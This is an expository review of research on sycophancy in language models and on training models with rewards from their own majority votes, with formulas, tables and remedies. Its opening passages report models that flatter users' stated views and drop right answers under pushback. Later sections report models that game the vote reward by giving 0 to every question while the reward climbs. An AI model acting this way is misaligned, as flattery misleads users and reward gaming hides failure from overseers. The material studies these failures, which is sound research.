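Current models still agree with users too readily. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, sided with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral. When users said they liked a text, the model's feedback on it was more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. But on ordinary exam questions with no user opinion attached, the model was about as accurate when told to agree as when told to put accuracy first. The instruction to agree seems to have changed the model's answers to people who stated a view without reducing its ability to answer correctly.

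Under pressure, models tend to give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) describes a test in which six models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and then had each answer contradicted. The models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 6.3 points, but the switching rates imply a fall of about 13, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

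Sycophancy varies a lot by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users and raters can seldom check whether advice on such topics is right.

Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but cautioned about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can also be too discouraging. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore be more sycophantic in practice than in tests with anonymous prompts.

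## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Researchers have also trained models without any of the outside judgment that raters and users provide, by rewarding each answer that matches the model's most frequent answer to the same question. This majority-vote reward can roughly double a model's accuracy in mathematics. If training goes on too long, however, the model can end up giving the same answer to every question.

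Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without showing them the correct answers:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and uses the most frequent one as the label, even if far fewer than half of the answers agree on it.
3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
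4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely. When the question comes up again, the model votes again.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult contest problems. It also improved from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

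If a model's most common answer is right but makes up only half of its answers, rewarding that answer will make the model give it more consistently, which explains some of the improvement. But the reward can't correct the most common answer when it is wrong. If the correct answer is 15, but 40% of the model's answers are 12 and 35% are 15, every round rewards 12. The vote contains no outside information, yet the share of MATH-500 questions on which the most common answer was right rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

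### Right rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly right rewards. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Two answers are correct, three share the same mistake, and the other 11 are all different and wrong. The vote picks the shared mistake as the label, but the 11 other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

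This figure is less impressive than it looks because the model initially solved only about 13% of these problems. A program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example with 16 answers, the reward goes to three of the 14 wrong answers and neither of the two right ones. The approval rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones, which Rad and colleagues call *J*, is 0 − 3/14 = −0.21. Training on that question alone would make the model worse at it. A wrong label does less damage when the model's mistakes are scattered, but any improvement has to come from other questions.

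### One update for many questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how rewarding a model for agreeing with itself could make it more accurate. For each question, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how much to change each of the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely. The program adds up the gradients from many questions before changing the model. If right answers to many questions share a habit, such as careful intermediate steps, the combined change strengthens that habit on all questions, including those where the vote was wrong.

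A question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the measured change in the model's answers to it. The first batch for one model, Qwen3-4B, included 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong but at least one answer was right. The vote-based update still made right answers more likely on an estimated 82% of these questions.

Wrong labels therefore matter only if their effects add up. Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into two parts:

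vote-based update = (1 − *k*) × true-label update + *E*.

The number *k* is the shrinkage. If it is 0.1, the model moves 10% less far in the direction that true labels would have sent it, much as if the learning rate were lower. *E* is the part at right angles to that direction. Its length divided by the length of the true-label update is the misdirection, *R*, and is given by

*R*² = *ε* (*s*ₑ²/*s*²) × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*).

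Here *B* is the number of questions, and *ε* is the share with a wrong label. The symbol *s* stands for the typical length of one question's true-label gradient, and *sₑ* for the typical length of the sideways error from one wrong label. The quantity *ρ* measures how well the gradients line up across questions, and *ρₑ* measures the same for the errors. Both are 1 for identical arrows and 0 on average for arrows in unrelated directions.

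Suppose half of the labels are wrong, *s* = *sₑ*, and *ρ* = 0.02. With 256 questions and unrelated errors, *R*² is 0.5/(1 + 255 × 0.02) = 0.082, so *R* is 0.29. Without shrinkage, the vote-based update points 16 degrees away from the update based on true labels. The table compares this case with one where the errors are as aligned as the true gradients.

| Questions per update | Angle if errors are unrelated (*ρₑ* = 0) | Angle if errors line up (*ρₑ* = 0.02) |
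|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 25,600 | 2° | 27° |

A hundred unrelated errors of equal size add up to only about ten times the size of one, while the shared part of the true gradients grows in proportion to the number of questions. So even with half of the labels wrong, a large enough batch gives nearly the right direction. If the errors also have a shared part, that part grows just as fast, and increasing the batch size doesn't remove it.

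In Qwen3-4B, the true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had an average alignment of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards produced. The angle between the vote-based update and the true-label update was 22 degrees at the start of training and 14 degrees after 20 steps.

Wilson and colleagues also estimated the angle that would remain between vote and true-label updates with unlimited questions. Even two true-label updates point in slightly different directions when they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and measured the cosine between updates from different halves. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If *X* is the cosine between a vote update and a true-label update, *Y* the cosine between two true-label updates,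 and *Z* the cosine between two vote updates, then *X*/√(*YZ*) estimates the vote–true-label cosine without the sampling noise.

| Model | True labels vs. true labels | Votes vs. true labels | Votes vs. true labels, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
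| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error. All five are compatible with 1, although the two Llama models' estimates are also compatible with values as low as 0.92 and 0.94.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no gradient there, although votes often do. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The cosine without noise was still 0.985, so the extra errors, though large, were mostly unrelated.

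### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues corrupted true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B in two ways to separate the effect of how many rewards were wrong from the effect of which ones were wrong. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped the same share by taking rewards away from the longest right answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the cosine similarity between each version's update and the true-label update, after removing sampling noise.

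| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping rewards at random only shrinks the update, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiment with inverted test results. With the length rule, flipping 20% of the rewards removes most of the update in the useful direction, and flipping 30% pushes it slightly in the opposite direction.

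Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same answers and had a cosine of 0.997. A learned reward model, which rates answers on general signs of quality, had a cosine of 0.982. The loss is small but larger than sampling error would explain.

By this account, majority voting should fail on common misconceptions, since the same mistaken belief can affect many questions. Wilson and colleagues expect this too, but they tested only mathematics.

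### Where true labels still do better

Training on votes and training on true labels can give different results even if both push a model in the same direction at each step. After 20 steps on a separate set of problems, training on votes had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy with a single answer to each MATH-500 question by 23.7 percentage points, about nine tenths of the 26.2-point gain from true labels. It had raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true labels.

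Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority at first, and 13 of these had a right one after training with votes. Drawing a new set of answers from the original model would have corrected only about a third as many. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems. The theory explains how training with votes can produce large gains, but the gain in these runs was only 2.6 points, compared with 18.8 in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and trained on the test questions themselves.

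Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain why true labels end up ahead. Doubling the number of questions per step didn't close the gap. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so the small part they share may matter more in a longer run.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematical ability. Whichever labels are used in training, the program gives no reward for an answer it can't read. When Wilson and colleagues trained with true labels, the share of readable answers rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. They also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and all their full training runs used a Qwen model. Zuo and colleagues found gains in models from other families too, though these were usually smaller.

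### The same answer to every question

A model can earn a perfect majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, gave the example of a model that answers 0 to every math problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to do this on science questions. After 846 training steps, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's other answers to those questions were also 0.

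In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tracked such a collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on others. Its peak accuracy was about twice the original for all three sets. With the hardest set, of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The majority-vote reward jumped at the same time, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the model had greatly improved. In fact, it was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

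In Wilson and colleagues' terms, a tendency to answer 0 is an error that all questions share. They found no large shared error, but they may have stopped too early to see one. Their 20 steps covered 5,120 questions, while Shafayat and colleagues' peak came after 6,400 to 9,600. Wilson and colleagues also estimate that for Qwen3-4B, the shared part of the true gradients begins to dominate at roughly 37 to 50 questions, so Shafayat and colleagues' updates, which used only 16 questions each, may have given errors more influence.

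Training on a small test set was more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 AIME problems, it soon settled on one answer to each. All its answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so training had nothing left to reinforce. They suggest that a large supply of new problems makes collapse more likely because the model keeps earning rewards for finding a shortcut that works on all of them.

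### Wrong majorities that grow

A model can also become more certain of particular mistakes without collapsing. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a question with 32 answers, of which 18 share a mistake and receive the reward, 10 are right and 4 contain other errors. If the update affected only this question, one unit of *β*, the measure of optimization pressure from the training on user approval, would raise the mistake's share from 56% to 78% and cut the right answer's from 31% to 16%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also illustrates how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round.

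Lucky hits become rarer as the most frequent answer becomes more common. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' AIME training, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, so a wrong label could give few undeserved rewards. If the same wrong answer grew to 60% of all answers, 60% would be wrongly rewarded. Training on the same questions repeatedly adds to the risk, and Zuo and colleagues went over the AIME problems 80 times.

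Shen and colleagues checked the rewards given to a small Qwen model as it trained on MATH-500 problems, and found that 94.7% were correct at the beginning and 94.2% at the end. In the final stage, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers. These made up only about 5% of all rewards, but training makes those wrong answers more likely. When a different small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on AIME problems and got most of them wrong, only 61% of the rewards were correct.

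Training can improve a model's answers to some questions and worsen its answers to others in the same run. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small model sometimes learned to solve contest problems that its majority answer had initially got wrong. On other problems, its majority answer went from right to wrong. The analysis suggests that the gains came from reasoning learned on related problems, and the losses from repeatedly rewarding wrong majority answers.

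In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) simulated what happens when most evaluators share a bias. Their learner chose repeatedly among ten options and saw only the evaluators' scores. Methods that trusted the consensus worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased, did somewhat worse at 40%, and failed at 60%. The threshold for failure therefore lay between 40% and 60%, as one would expect from Condorcet's theorem. The simulation didn't include language models, so it doesn't show how often a model's answers cross that threshold.

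Their own method occasionally compares evaluators' scores with a fact the learner can verify, and gives less weight to evaluators who get it wrong. It worked even when 80% of evaluators were biased. When all of them were biased, it correctly stopped relying on them but had no information left to learn from.

### Abstaining, checking and proving

The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse, at least for three passes through them. They could pick these problems without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities among the model's answers.

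Their third remedy was to take all labels from the original model's votes and never update them. A model can't earn rewards from such labels by giving the same answer to everything. Training became more stable, and the results were about as good. However, the fixed labels may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as new ones but delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for new ones.

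*Co-rewarding* (2025) avoided a sharp decline in three Qwen models by also using rephrased questions, so that answers had to agree across wordings. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods usually only delay the problem, because a shortcut can spread to every wording.

Another approach is to withhold the reward when the majority is weak. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. With 32 answers per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for plain majority voting. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, on which plain voting made the model worse. On the other four, the average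 gain over plain voting was 2.8 points.

Abstaining wouldn't help with Shen and colleagues' example. The wrong answer there has 56% of the votes and a lead of 25 points, so it easily passes both tests.

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) instead gives more weight to answers that have similar reasoning and that the model was more confident in. A correct answer can then win even when a wrong one is more common. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for a simple vote. The method still relies on the model's own judgment, and Mehrish and Vascon note that it can fail when the model is more confident in wrong answers.

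Shen and colleagues add outside information by training a second model, the checker, on questions with known answers rather than on another vote. The checker examines the leading answer and, if it rejects that one, the runner-up. If it rejects both, no answer is rewarded. On one set of contest problems, the share of correct rewards rose from 75% to 89%, and final accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4%. The checker still misses some kinds of errors.

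Chen and colleagues use the vote only to decide which answer to check. A program translates the question and the leading answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tries to prove that the answer is right. If it succeeds, all answers that match the leading one get the reward. If it fails, those answers get a small penalty, and the reward for each other answer depends on how common it is among the rest. Checking only one answer per question reduces the computation needed. Models trained this way solved about as many problems on the first attempt as models trained with true labels.

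If the translation into formal language is faithful, a proof shows that the answer is correct, because a wrong answer can't be proved no matter how many of the model's attempts agree on it. But failing to find a proof doesn't mean the answer is wrong, so the method can also penalize right answers. It works only for questions that someone can state formally, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

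### Labels that predict one another

Agreement can also be measured across answers to different questions. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues proposed Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose a model has to mark 100 solutions to math problems as right or wrong. The method hides one label at a time and measures how well the model can predict it from the other 99. It then looks for the set of labels that the model predicts most confidently in this way. Marking every solution as right would make each label easy to predict, so the method also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as right.

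The idea is that a model which already distinguishes right from wrong solutions can predict labels based on that distinction more easily than arbitrary ones. In tests on math solutions and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The method recovers a distinction the model has already learned, and a model can have learned that a belief is false yet still often repeat it. Success on misconceptions is therefore consistent with the expectation that majority voting will fail there.

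But the objective rewards any concept that sorts the examples consistently. In one test, the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because they gave the model no indication that this was the distinction they wanted. A more natural concept can also replace truth, as political leaning did in Canavan and colleagues' test on political statements. Labels based on political leaning could predict one another very well, so their coherence wouldn't reveal the mistake.
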